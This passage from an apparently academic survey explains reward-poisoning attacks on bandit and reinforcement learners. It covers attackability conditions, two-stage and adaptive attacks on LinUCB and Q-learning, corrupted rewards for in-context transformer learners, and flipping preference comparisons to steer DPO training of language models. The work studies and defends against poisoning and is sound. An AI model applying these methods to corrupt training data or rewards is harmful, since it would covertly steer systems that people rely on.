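The limit on length keeps false rewards on the same scale as real ones. The largest ε is the attackability index, and by the theorem, the environment is attackable exactly when this index is above 0. With only the long and medium articles, the index is about 0.87, reached when the second weight is −0.87. Adding the short article lowers the index to 0.

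The test depends on the rivals' features and the target's own mean, but not on the rivals' true means. This makes it easier to apply, because an attacker needs to estimate only one number.

A positive index gives an attack directly. Let θ̃ = θ∥ + θ⊥ for the best θ⊥. Whenever the learner pulls a rival, the attacker replaces the reward with x_a·θ̃ plus noise. It never alters the target's rewards, which have the same mean under θ̃ as under the true parameter. The observed rewards are therefore consistent with a linear bandit whose parameter is θ̃, where the target is the best arm by a margin equal to the index. As with the oracle attack on a plain bandit, any low-regret learner then settles on the target, and the attacker's total change to the rewards is o(T).

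Conversely, Wang and colleagues show that no attack with cost o(T) succeeds against LinUCB when the index is not positive. Suppose one did. After nearly T pulls, the target's bonus has almost vanished and its estimated mean is close to the truth. The rivals have been pulled far less and still have larger bonuses, so LinUCB can keep pulling the target only if its estimated means for all the rivals are below the target's. LinUCB's parameter estimate would then solve the program with a positive ε, which contradicts the assumption that the index is not positive.

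Their example shows how impossibility depends on cost. The target has features (0, 1), its rivals have (1, 2) and (−1, 2), and the parameter is (1, 1), so the true means are 1, 3 and 1. The rivals' estimated means add up to four times the second weight. Under a low-cost attack that weight stays near 1, so at least one rival always has an estimated mean of about 2 or more, and the index is −1. An attacker could still make the target look best by driving the second weight below 0, since the target could then have the highest estimated mean. This would require changing the target's reward by more than 1 in almost every round, at a cost proportional to T.

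### The boundary, and what the condition protects

An index of exactly 0, as in the example with three article lengths, needs more care. In that example, the medium article's features are the average of the other two articles' features, so by the triangle inequality its LinUCB index is strictly lower than the average of theirs. LinUCB therefore never chooses the medium article, whatever scores it receives and however large the attacker's budget.

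In other cases with an index of 0, an attack can succeed. Suppose the target has features (1, 0), the rivals have features (2, 1) and (2, −1), and the true parameter is (0, 0.3). The target's mean is then 0, the rivals' means are 0.3 and −0.3, and the index is 0. The attacker reports rewards as if the parameter were (−η, 0) for a small η > 0, which gives the target a mean of −η and both rivals a mean of −2η. With η = T^(−1/4), lowering the target's rewards changes them by about T^(3/4) in total. A learner with regret of order √T pulls the rivals on the order of T^(3/4) times, so the total change to all rewards is o(T).

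The proof fails in this case because it assumes that the attacker's effect on the target arm's average vanishes faster than the other arms' bonuses, which is not true for every attack cost below T. The theorem still holds when the index is negative. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) extends the condition to problems with many steps and also classifies a gap of 0 as unattackable.

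If all the feature lists have length 1 and the target's mean is positive, the environment is always attackable, because the attacker can set θ⊥ to zero and each rival's mean becomes the target's mean multiplied by a number below 1. Rescaling the long and short articles' features to length 1 would give both a mean of about 0.35 under θ∥ = (0.5, 0), well below the medium article's 0.5. Many systems normalise features this way, which removes the protection for every target with a positive mean.

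A negative index protects only one target. An attacker cannot steer the site with three articles to the medium one, but can steer it to the short one. With θ̃ = (0.1, −0.1), the short article keeps its true mean of 0.2, while the medium and long articles drop to 0.1 and 0. The site then loses 0.6 points per visit, compared with 0.3 if it had been steered to the medium article.

The protection also requires a learner that uses the shared parameter. An environment is defined as unattackable if some low-regret learner resists every attack that makes only a small total change to the rewards, and the proof uses LinUCB as that learner. A plain UCB learner that ignores the features and averages each article's scores separately also has low regret on these three articles, but the attacks on UCB described earlier would make it show the medium one. Plain bandits correspond to linear bandits in which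 each arm has a feature of its own, so lowering one arm's rewards doesn't change the learner's estimates of the others.

Wang and colleagues were the first to use the term "attackability", according to *Adversarial Attacks on Combinatorial Multi-Armed Bandits* (2023), which extends the question to learners that pull several arms at once.

### Attacking without knowing the parameter

An attacker who does not know the target's mean cannot run the test at the start. The attacker also cannot safely guess a θ̃, because in some environments only a narrow range of parameters works. Wang and colleagues therefore split the attack into two stages.

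1. For the first T₁ rounds, the attacker alters all the rewards, including the target's, to match a parameter θ₀ under which the target is best by the widest margin. If no parameter makes the target best, the attacker gives up.
2. The learner now pulls the target in most rounds, and the attacker records the clean rewards. Their average gives an estimate of θ∥.
3. The attacker solves the program with this estimate. If the index is not positive, it stops. Otherwise it reports the rivals' rewards according to θ̃ for the rest of the run and leaves the target's alone.

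Against LinUCB, the last step has one exception. The first time the learner pulls the target after round T₁, the attacker adds a single large correction to the reward. It makes up the difference between the target's earlier false rewards, which were based on θ₀, and what they would have been under θ̃. On the site with only the long and medium articles, θ₀ is (0, −1), so the medium article scores about 0 instead of 0.5 in the first stage. If the learner pulled it 100 times in that stage, the correction is about 50 points in one score. The attacker could not report a score that large on a site that scores articles from 0 to 1.

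The best length for the first stage balances two errors. If the stage is short, the estimate of the target's mean is poor, and every genuine target reward later in the run differs slightly from what θ̃ predicts. If it is long, the learner collects more rewards that follow the wrong parameter. For LinUCB, the best length is T₁ = √T, which makes both the attack cost and the number of non-target pulls of order T^(3/4), up to logarithms. For 100,000 rounds, that is about 5,600, ignoring constants.

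Wang and colleagues also attacked Robust Phase Elimination, a learner from *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* designed to withstand corrupted rewards. Its regret grows with the square of the corruption, so the attacker has to keep the first stage shorter, at T^(2/5) rounds, and the total corruption needed rises to order T^(4/5). This is consistent with the learner's guarantee, which covers only corruption that grows more slowly than √T. LinUCB, which has no special defence, also keeps its regret sublinear under that condition, though with a worse dependence on the amount of corruption.

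The total reward changes in these attacks are far above the √log T that suffices against plain UCB. Nobody has shown that such large changes are necessary, and Wang and colleagues leave open both the lower bound and whether one attack could work against every low-regret learner without knowing θ. A learner could also detect the attack by testing for the change in rewards between the stages.

### Simulations of the two-stage attack

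Wang and colleagues compared the two-stage attack with the version in which the attacker knows θ, using simulations with 30 arms, 10 features per arm, noise of σ = 0.1 and 10,000 rounds, averaged over 10 runs. Under both attacks, LinUCB and Robust Phase Elimination pulled the target in a number of rounds proportional to T, while the attack cost grew more slowly than T. The two-stage attack had the higher cost, mostly because it alters almost every reward in its first stage. Robust Phase Elimination had a higher attack cost than LinUCB and pulled the target less often.

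Wang and colleagues redrew each environment until it was attackable, so the simulations do not measure how common unattackable environments are. All the features had length 1, so an attack is possible whenever the target arm's mean is positive. When the mean is negative, the attacker needs a direction that lowers all 29 rivals at once, and with random features one exists less than 2% of the time. Roughly half of the random environments must therefore have been unattackable.

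A separate test measured how often the attacker wrongly gives up. It used three arms and an index of only 0.005, so a small error in the target's estimated mean could reverse the attacker's decision. With σ = 0.1, about 10 rounds of the first stage were enough for a correct decision. With σ up to 0.3, wrong decisions almost disappeared after 50 rounds, fewer than the 100 the attack itself would use. The third arm's features are printed as (−2, 0), which would make the index negative. This is probably a misprint, since (−1, 0) gives an index of about 0.0045, consistent with the reported value.

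### False contexts

An attacker may be able to alter the visitor features the learner sees instead of the reward. Garcelon and colleagues showed that this also works against LinUCB when each arm has its own weights. Whenever LinUCB is about to pull a rival arm, the attacker multiplies the visitor's features by a large factor. Both terms of the index grow by that factor, so LinUCB still pulls the same arm, but it records an ordinary reward with very large features. This shrinks its estimate of the rival's weights. With a factor of 10, an article worth 0.65 to a visitor soon looks worth about 0.065.

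The attacker has to know a lower bound on the target's mean reward and predict which arm the learner will pull. In runs of a million rounds where 30% of the arms were targets, LinUCB pulled a target 98% to 99.6% of the time, compared with 27% to 31% without the attack. The attack had almost no effect on linear Thompson sampling, whose choices are random, on simulated data, but it succeeded on both sets of real ratings. *Efficient Action Poisoning Attacks on Linear Contextual Bandits* (2021) studies a different attack, in which the attacker changes the learner's chosen arm.

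The attack in *An Adversarial Nested Bandit Approach for Neural Contextual Bandits* (Telikani and Gandomi, 2026) does not require the attacker to know the learner's rule. The attacker sees only the true contexts and the arms the learner pulls. It uses these to train a model that imitates the learner, then uses the model to find small changes to the features that should lead the learner to the choice the attacker wants. The attacker also runs its own bandit algorithm to learn how much weight to give to success and how much to avoiding two kinds of detection.

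The attack was tested over 5,000 rounds on learners that use neural networks instead of a linear model. On restaurant data from Yelp, it succeeded 78.8% of the time against a standard learner and 53.4% against one designed to resist corruption. The attacker intervened in at most a few hundred rounds and could choose a different target each time, so these figures do not mean that it controlled the learner for the whole run.

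## Reinforcement learning: poisoning rewards over many steps

Reinforcement learning covers problems where a choice affects both the immediate reward and the situation in which the learner makes its next choice. For example, when a site's readers click through several articles in a row, a dull first article may end the visit. A contextual bandit instead assumes that the article shown has no effect on who arrives next.

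The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each step the learner is in some state, such as "has just read two sports stories", and chooses an action, which plays the role of an arm. The environment returns a reward and moves the learner to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. A policy assigns an action to every state. Many problems run in episodes, and the learner returns to a starting state after each one. A plain bandit is an MDP with one state.

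In an MDP, the attacker has a target policy instead of a target arm.

### Q-learning and how a false reward spreads

Q-learning is a common learner for these problems. For each state s and action a it keeps a number Q(s, a), its estimate of the total reward it will collect if it takes a in s and acts as well as possible afterwards. It usually discounts later rewards by a factor γ for every step of delay, so with γ = 0.9 a reward of 1 two steps ahead counts as 0.81. After taking a in s, receiving the reward r and arriving in s′, the learner updates one number:

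Q(s, a) ← (1 − η)·Q(s, a) + η·(r + γ·max Q(s′, a′))

Here η is the learning rate, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. With probability ε the learner picks an action at random, and otherwise it takes the action with the highest Q-value. With one state and one-step episodes, the term with γ disappears. A learning rate of 1/N then makes Q the average reward, so the learner is the ε-greedy algorithm from the first attack.

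*Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) illustrates its attacks on Q-learning with a chain of five states. The rightmost state is the goal. In the other four, the learner moves left or right, except that moving left from state 1 leaves it in state 1. Every move gives a reward of −0.1, and reaching the goal gives a reward of 1. With γ = 0.9, the correct Q-values are as follows.

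| State | Move right | Move left | Lead of moving right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (far left) | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| 4 (next to the goal) | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.36 |

The best policy is to move right in every state. The attacker wants the learner to move right everywhere except in state 1, where it should keep bumping into the wall.

A false reward in one state changes the values of the states that lead to it. If the attacker subtracts 0.2 from the reward for reaching the goal, the value of moving right from state 4 drops from 0.90 to 0.70. The values of states 3, 2 and 1 then drop by 0.18, 0.16 and 0.15, although the attacker never changed their rewards.

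The attacker also has to deal with states the learner seldom visits. A false reward for bumping into the wall has no effect until the learner reaches state 1, and a learner that already moves right everywhere rarely goes there.

### How large each change must be

Zhang and colleagues limit the size of each change to a reward instead of the total. Let b be the most the attacker can add or subtract in one step. They prove that if the learner keeps trying every action in every state and its learning rate shrinks suitably, then after enough steps all its Q-values stay within b/(1 − γ) of the correct ones, whatever the attacker does. The bound is b + γb + γ²b + …, the effect of the largest possible change at every future step.

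The proof compares the learner with two imaginary ones that go through the same states and actions, one with b added to every reward and the other with b subtracted. The real learner's values always lie between those of the imaginary learners, which converge to the correct values plus and minus b/(1 − γ).

To reverse the order of two actions, an attacker can lower the value of one by at most b/(1 − γ) and raise the value of the other by at most the same amount. If b is less than (1 − γ)/2 times the smallest lead of the best action in any state, the learner eventually finds the optimal policy despite the attack. If b is less than (1 − γ)/2 times the largest lead the attacker must overturn, the attacker cannot enforce the target policy, though the learner may not find the optimal one either. In the chain, both thresholds are 0.0069, because state 1 has the smallest lead and is the only state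 where the target policy differs from the optimal one. Zhang and colleagues suggest designing rewards so that good actions lead bad ones by a wide margin.

An attack certainly exists when b is more than (1 + γ)/2 times the largest lead to overturn, which is 0.132 in the chain. To build it, the attacker raises the correct Q-value of each target action by b/(1 + γ) and lowers those of the other actions by the same amount. It then works out which rewards would make these the correct values:

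reward(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ · (expected highest Q-value in the next state)

Each reward changes by at most b/(1 + γ) + γb/(1 + γ) = b. If the attacker reports these rewards, the learner converges to the target policy.

In the chain, the two thresholds differ by a factor of 19, and what happens between them is not known from the theory. Zhang and colleagues found in simulations that attacks still worked at b = 0.1, so the upper threshold, 0.132, is not the true boundary.

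This attack also alters the rewards of the target actions. With b = 0.2, it changes every reward in the chain by at least 0.01, even after the learner has adopted the target policy, so the total change grows in proportion to the number of steps. Zhang and colleagues instead define "attack cost" as the number of steps at which the learner's Q-values do not yet favour the target policy.

### Attacks that adapt to the learner

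The attack just described is fixed, since each change depends only on the state and the action. It can be very slow because the learner has to reach rarely visited states through its own exploration. Suppose the learner starts next to the goal, moves right by default, and explores with probability 0.1. It then moves left with probability 0.05 at each step and takes about 8,000 steps on average to reach state 1. Adding one state to the chain raises the average to about 153,000 steps, and each further state multiplies it by about 19.

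Zhang and colleagues prove an upper bound for the fixed attack that grows as the fifth power of the covering time, the number of steps the learner needs to try every action in every state. An upper bound does not prove that an attack must be slow, but the chain shows why it usually is.

Their fast adaptive attack avoids the wait by watching the learner's Q-values. After each action, the attacker chooses a reward so that the update puts the action's value just above the others if the attacker wants that action, and just below the value of the best wanted action otherwise. Suppose the learner has the correct values in the table and a learning rate of 0.9. When it moves right from state 1, the attacker subtracts a little more than 0.15 from the reward. The update lowers the value of moving right by 0.14, and the learner now prefers the wall.

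If the learning rate is lower, the attacker has to change the reward more. At a rate of 0.01, the same reversal would take a change of about 14.

The attacker also uses false rewards to steer the learner. It ranks the states where it wants a particular action by their distance from the start and begins with the farthest. For each one, it teaches the learner the shortest route there, then the wanted action, and moves on without undoing what it taught in the states it has finished. In the chain, it first steers the learner to the left end and teaches it to bump into the wall. It starts there because if it first taught the learner to move right from state 2, the learner could reach state 1 only by exploring.

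The theorem assumes that b is large enough for the attacker to make every change it wants. The expected number of steps before the learner adopts the target policy is then at most

k·|S||A|H/(1 − ε) + |A|/(1 − ε) · (|A|/ε)^k · D,

where k is the number of states in which the attacker wants a particular action, |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, H is the longest episode and D is the longest expected travel time between two states. In a grid, D grows at most as |S|². The bound is therefore polynomial in the number of states if k is at most of order log |S|. It is exponential in k because every finished state may send the learner the wrong way, and the learner gets past it only by exploring.

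The bound is far from tight. If the attacker specifies an action in all four states of the chain, the second term alone exceeds 350,000 steps. In simulations, the attack took about 30 steps.

### Simulations on chains, grids and a neural network

Zhang and colleagues ran Q-learning on the chain for 100,000 steps, with 1,000 trials per setting. The fixed attack with limit b = 0.2 needed about 9,430 steps to enforce the target policy, while the adaptive attack with b = 1 needed 30.4. The adaptive attack had a higher limit, but raising the limit helped the fixed attacks only a little. At b = 0.1, adaptive attacks were no better than fixed ones.

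The attacker can also use reinforcement learning. Its state includes the learner's Q-values, its action is the change to the reward, and a deep learning algorithm called TD3 searches for a good attack. On its own, TD3 did not teach the learner every target action in any of four experiments, perhaps because it seldom reached the remote states. When it started from the hand-designed attack, it cut the time on the five-state chain to 13 steps. For one of the two target policies tested on a 100-square grid, it cut the time from about 1,000 steps to about 500.

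In chains of 3 to 12 states with b = 2, the time needed by the best fixed attack grew roughly exponentially with chain length. The time needed by both adaptive attacks grew in proportion to length, which is better than the theorem guarantees.

In a last experiment, Zhang and colleagues attacked a neural network that had already learned to balance a pole on a cart, earning a reward of 1 per step. To keep the problem manageable, they froze all but the network's last layer. One attack subtracted 1.1 from every reward, so keeping the pole up earned −0.1 per step. The attack that TD3 found ruined the network's performance much faster.

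### Unknown learners in unknown environments

The adaptive attacker knows the whole environment and sees every Q-value. Rakhsha, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning*, remove both advantages. They start from an attack for a known environment that, like the oracle attack on bandits, never changes the target's rewards. From the reward of any other action a in state s it subtracts

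max{0, Q†(s, a) − V†(s) + ξ/μ(s)}.

V†(s) is the total reward from following the target policy from s, Q†(s, a) is the total from taking a once and then following the target policy, and ξ is a small margin. The factor μ(s) measures how often a learner that deviates only in s would visit s. The margin is larger for rarely visited states because a mistake there hardly lowers the learner's overall return, so a good learner may still make it.

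In the chain, following the target policy from state 1 loses 0.1 at every step, for a total value of −1. Moving right once and then following the target policy has a value of 0.39. The attacker must therefore subtract about 1.39 whenever the learner moves right from state 1, and with a small enough margin it can leave all other rewards unchanged. The subtraction is about ten times the limit of 0.132 for the fixed attack, but the attacker makes this change only when the learner deviates, so the total change grows more slowly than the number of steps, as it does in a bandit.

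The approach belongs to work on policy teaching. *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (2020) also considers attackers who change how the environment moves between states, and tests the attacks on Q-learning and UCRL, a relative of UCB for MDPs.

An attacker who doesn't know the environment cannot calculate V† or Q†. Rakhsha and colleagues consider a sequence of L learners that take turns in the same environment for T steps each, such as personal assistants that adapt to similar users. Their attack, U2, uses the early learners to explore the environment. It replaces every reward they receive with 0 or 1, chosen with equal probability. All actions then look equally good, so a learner that reliably finds near-optimal policies has to keep testing each one in case one is slightly better than the rest. As the learners explore, the attacker records the true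 rewards and state transitions.

Once the attacker has enough data, it forms the set of all environments consistent with that data. For the remaining learners, it uses the formula above with the most pessimistic values in this set, so that the reduction is large enough whichever environment is true. Unlike the reductions in ACE, this one stays the same for the rest of the attack, so the learner's guarantee applies.

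Rakhsha and colleagues measure the change to the rewards plus a penalty for each step off the target policy, averaged per step over all the learners. This average shrinks towards zero as L and T grow, because the number of scouts grows only as log L. However, the attacker overwrites all T rewards of each scout, so the total change is proportional to T even if later learners need few changes. The method is useless against a single learner.

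*Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics* (2020) attacks deep learners that adjust their policy directly instead of estimating Q-values, also without knowing the environment. Rakhsha and colleagues say it performs strongly against standard algorithms of this type, but it has no comparable guarantees.

### What bounded rewards prevent

In a plain bandit with rewards between 0 and 1, an attacker can make any target arm with a positive mean look best by reporting 0 for every other arm. *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2022) shows that this can fail when an episode has more than one step. Its example has two states, A and B, two actions, stay and switch, and two steps per episode, with the following mean rewards.

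| State | Stay | Switch |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | 1 |
| B | 0.6 | 1 |

The attacker wants the learner to always stay in its current state, and may change a reward only when the learner deviates from this policy. Starting in state A, the learner earns a total of 0.5 by staying for both steps. If it instead switches to B and then stays there, it earns 0.6 in the second step, and the attacker cannot change this reward because staying in B follows the target policy. The attacker can lower the reward for the switch only to 0, so switching still earns a total of 0.6 and the learner prefers it.

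The restriction on the attacker matters here. If episodes often start in B, the attacker would have to change the reward for staying there a number of times proportional to the number of episodes. If they all start in A, a learner that follows the target policy never visits B. An attacker free of the restriction could then report 0.4 for staying in B, which would make the detour worth only 0.4, and would rarely need to do so.

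Rangi and colleagues also study an attacker who can change the learner's action before it takes effect. This power alone is not enough either. When the learner tries to switch from A, the attacker can make it stay, but the learner then earns 0.5, the same as under the target policy, so it has no reason to prefer staying.

An attacker that can change both actions and rewards can always succeed. Whenever the learner deviates, the attacker carries out the target action instead and reports a reward of 0. The learner never reaches B, and by trying to switch it loses the 0.25 it would have earned by staying. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the environment. If the learner's regret over T episodes is of order √T, the number of replaced actions and the total change to the rewards are also of order √T, up to logarithmic factors. Both grow as the smallest mean reward of a target action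 shrinks.

No attack can defeat every such learner with a total change well below √T. Chen, Du and Jamieson (2021) designed a version of BARBAR for reinforcement learning whose regret is of order √T + C² against an attacker who sees each action and makes a total change of C, so its regret stays sublinear in T when C is well below √T.

If rewards have no bounds, the attacker can do without replacing actions. It still needs to know the noise level and a range that contains all the mean rewards, but not how the environment moves between states. When the learner deviates with n steps left in the episode after the current one, the attacker reports

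(lowest plausible mean of the target action) − ξ − n · (highest plausible mean of any action − lowest plausible mean of any action).

The last term cancels the largest advantage the deviation could bring later. In the example, with exact estimates, the false reward for switching from A is 0.25 − ξ − (1 − 0.25) = −0.5 − ξ. The detour is then worth less than 0.1, while staying is worth 0.5.

The total change is again of order √T for a fixed ξ. U2's total change is larger because it spends whole runs learning how the environment moves, which this attack avoids by making larger individual changes. The proof relies on the learner's usual regret guarantee even though the false rewards drift as the attacker's estimates improve, so Garcelon and colleagues' objection to ACE applies here too.

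### Which environments an attacker can poison

Rangi and colleagues show that an attacker cannot reach some targets, but not how to identify them. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues give a test that identifies these targets in linear MDPs, where each state-action pair has a known list of features and the mean rewards and next-state probabilities are linear in those features. An ordinary MDP with finitely many states is a special case, with a separate feature for each state-action pair.

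The test extends the attackability condition for linear bandits, which is the case of one-step episodes. The attacker looks for false reward parameters, one list per step of the episode, that

- give the target action the highest Q-value, by a margin ε, in every state that the target policy can reach;
- leave the target action's mean reward unchanged in those states;
- stay within the size limit that the true parameters obey.

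There is an attack that works against every low-regret learner with total cost o(T) exactly when the largest possible ε is positive. In the example with states A and B, the largest possible ε is 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, so no such attack exists.

If the margin is positive, the attack works as it does on linear bandits, except that the attacker also reports false rewards in states that the target policy never visits. If the margin is negative, no attack of cost o(T) works against LSVI-UCB, a standard learner for linear MDPs that adds a UCB-style bonus to its Q-values. The argument for a margin of exactly 0 covers only attacks that satisfy the program's constraints. It doesn't cover the previous section's example of a successful attack at index 0, which breaks the second constraint by slightly lowering the target's rewards.

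An attacker who doesn't know the environment can use a two-stage attack like the one on linear bandits, and the total change to the rewards is again of order T^(3/4), up to logarithmic factors. The guarantee covers UCRL-type learners under several further conditions. If the attacker finds no suitable false rewards, the environment may still be vulnerable.

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues tested the condition on three standard control tasks: driving a car up a hill, making a two-legged "cheetah" run, and swinging up a pendulum. The attacker's targets were to make the car climb the opposite hill, the cheetah run backwards, and the pendulum stay out sideways. None of these tasks is linear, so they first trained a neural network to find features in which the task is approximately linear. Because training is random, the test classed some sets of features for the same task as vulnerable and others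 as robust. They collected 100 sets of each kind per task and attacked them for up to 20,000 episodes.

| Task | Vulnerable: learner adopted the target | Robust: learner did not |
|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 100% | 91% |
| Car | 98% | 88% |
| Pendulum | 97% | 93% |

The attack therefore succeeded in roughly one in ten cases classed as robust. The total change levelled off in every vulnerable case and kept growing in at least 92% of the robust ones.

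These results support the test as a predictor for a given set of features. They cannot show that a task itself is safe, because each task received both labels.

### Learners that adapt within their context

The learners so far follow hand-written rules. A transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, can instead acquire its learning rule through training. The Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT), which Lee and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains on many bandit problems to predict the best arm from a record of past pulls and rewards. On a new problem, its weights stay fixed, and it improves only because the record in its input, called the context, gets longer. An attacker who alters the rewards in that record can mislead it after training has ended.

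In *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2026), Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović measured the damage on five-armed bandits over 500 rounds, with means drawn at random between 0 and 1 and σ = 0.3. In 40% of rounds, the attacker shifts the reward by an amount that depends on the arm. It tries to lower the learner's true reward and has no target arm. Its limit of 3 applies to the combined size of the five shifts (the square root of the sum of their squares), not to the total change over the run, so it can alter rewards far more than the defences in the earlier section allow for.

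They then trained a transformer and a group of attackers together for 20 rounds. The attackers learned to reduce the transformer's reward, and the transformer learned to pick the best arm from the poisoned records. The table shows the average regret. Pulling arms at random would give a regret of about 167.

| Learner | No attack | Random shifts | Attacker trained against this learner |
|---|---|---|---|
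| DPT | 11.5 | 37.2 | 59.4 |
| DPT with adversarial training | 13.0 | 38.7 | 24.2 |
| Thompson sampling | 8.7 | 34.2 | 94.3 |
| Robust Thompson sampling | 10.2 | 33.9 | 92.5 |
| UCB | 16.0 | 38.1 | 88.1 |
| UCB with trimmed averages | 15.8 | 31.8 | 82.5 |

Adversarial training removed nearly three quarters of the regret the attack added, and made performance slightly worse when there was no attack. Sasnauskas and colleagues suggest that the transformer learned in training which rewards are plausible and can correct for the others. But the transformer did no better than the ordinary learners against random shifts.

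The protection also depends on the kind of attacker used in training. An attacker that chooses its changes based on the run's history raised the adversarially trained transformer's regret to 88.1. Training against such attackers lowered this to 37.1 but raised regret without an attack to about 21. The method needs someone to supply the best arm during training. When Sasnauskas and colleagues replaced 30% of those best-arm labels with the second-best arm, regret rose to 41.2 under attack and 25.9 without one.

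A similar test used a small MDP, a grid of 25 squares with one goal worth 1 per step and another worth 2. Here higher scores are better. An attack cut the plain transformer's total from 307 to 144. The adversarially trained transformer scored 242 under attack. Without an attack it scored 267, about 13% below the plain transformer. Natural policy gradient, a standard algorithm that adjusts its policy directly, scored 229 under its own attacker and 242 without one, after 100 practice episodes on each grid.

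### Poisoned preference data

A related offline attack targets the training of language models on human preferences, where people compare two answers and training favours the kind they prefer. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) studies an attacker who reverses some of the stored comparisons before training by Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which fits the model to the comparisons without estimating rewards. For a simplified model whose answer probabilities depend on a weighted sum of features, each reversal shifts the gradient, the direction in which training moves the weights, by an amount that does not depend on the current weights. The attacker therefore needs a set of reversals whose shifts add up to the right total, and the number of reversals must grow at least in proportion to the size of that total. If the shifts are small or point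 in very different directions, no set of a given size is enough. In one test on 50 comparisons from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, Yang and colleagues chose a target that seven reversals could reach, and both of their algorithms found exactly those seven. The test shows that an attacker can find a small set of reversals when one exists, but not how often one exists for a target the attacker cares about, or how the attack would work on a full language model.
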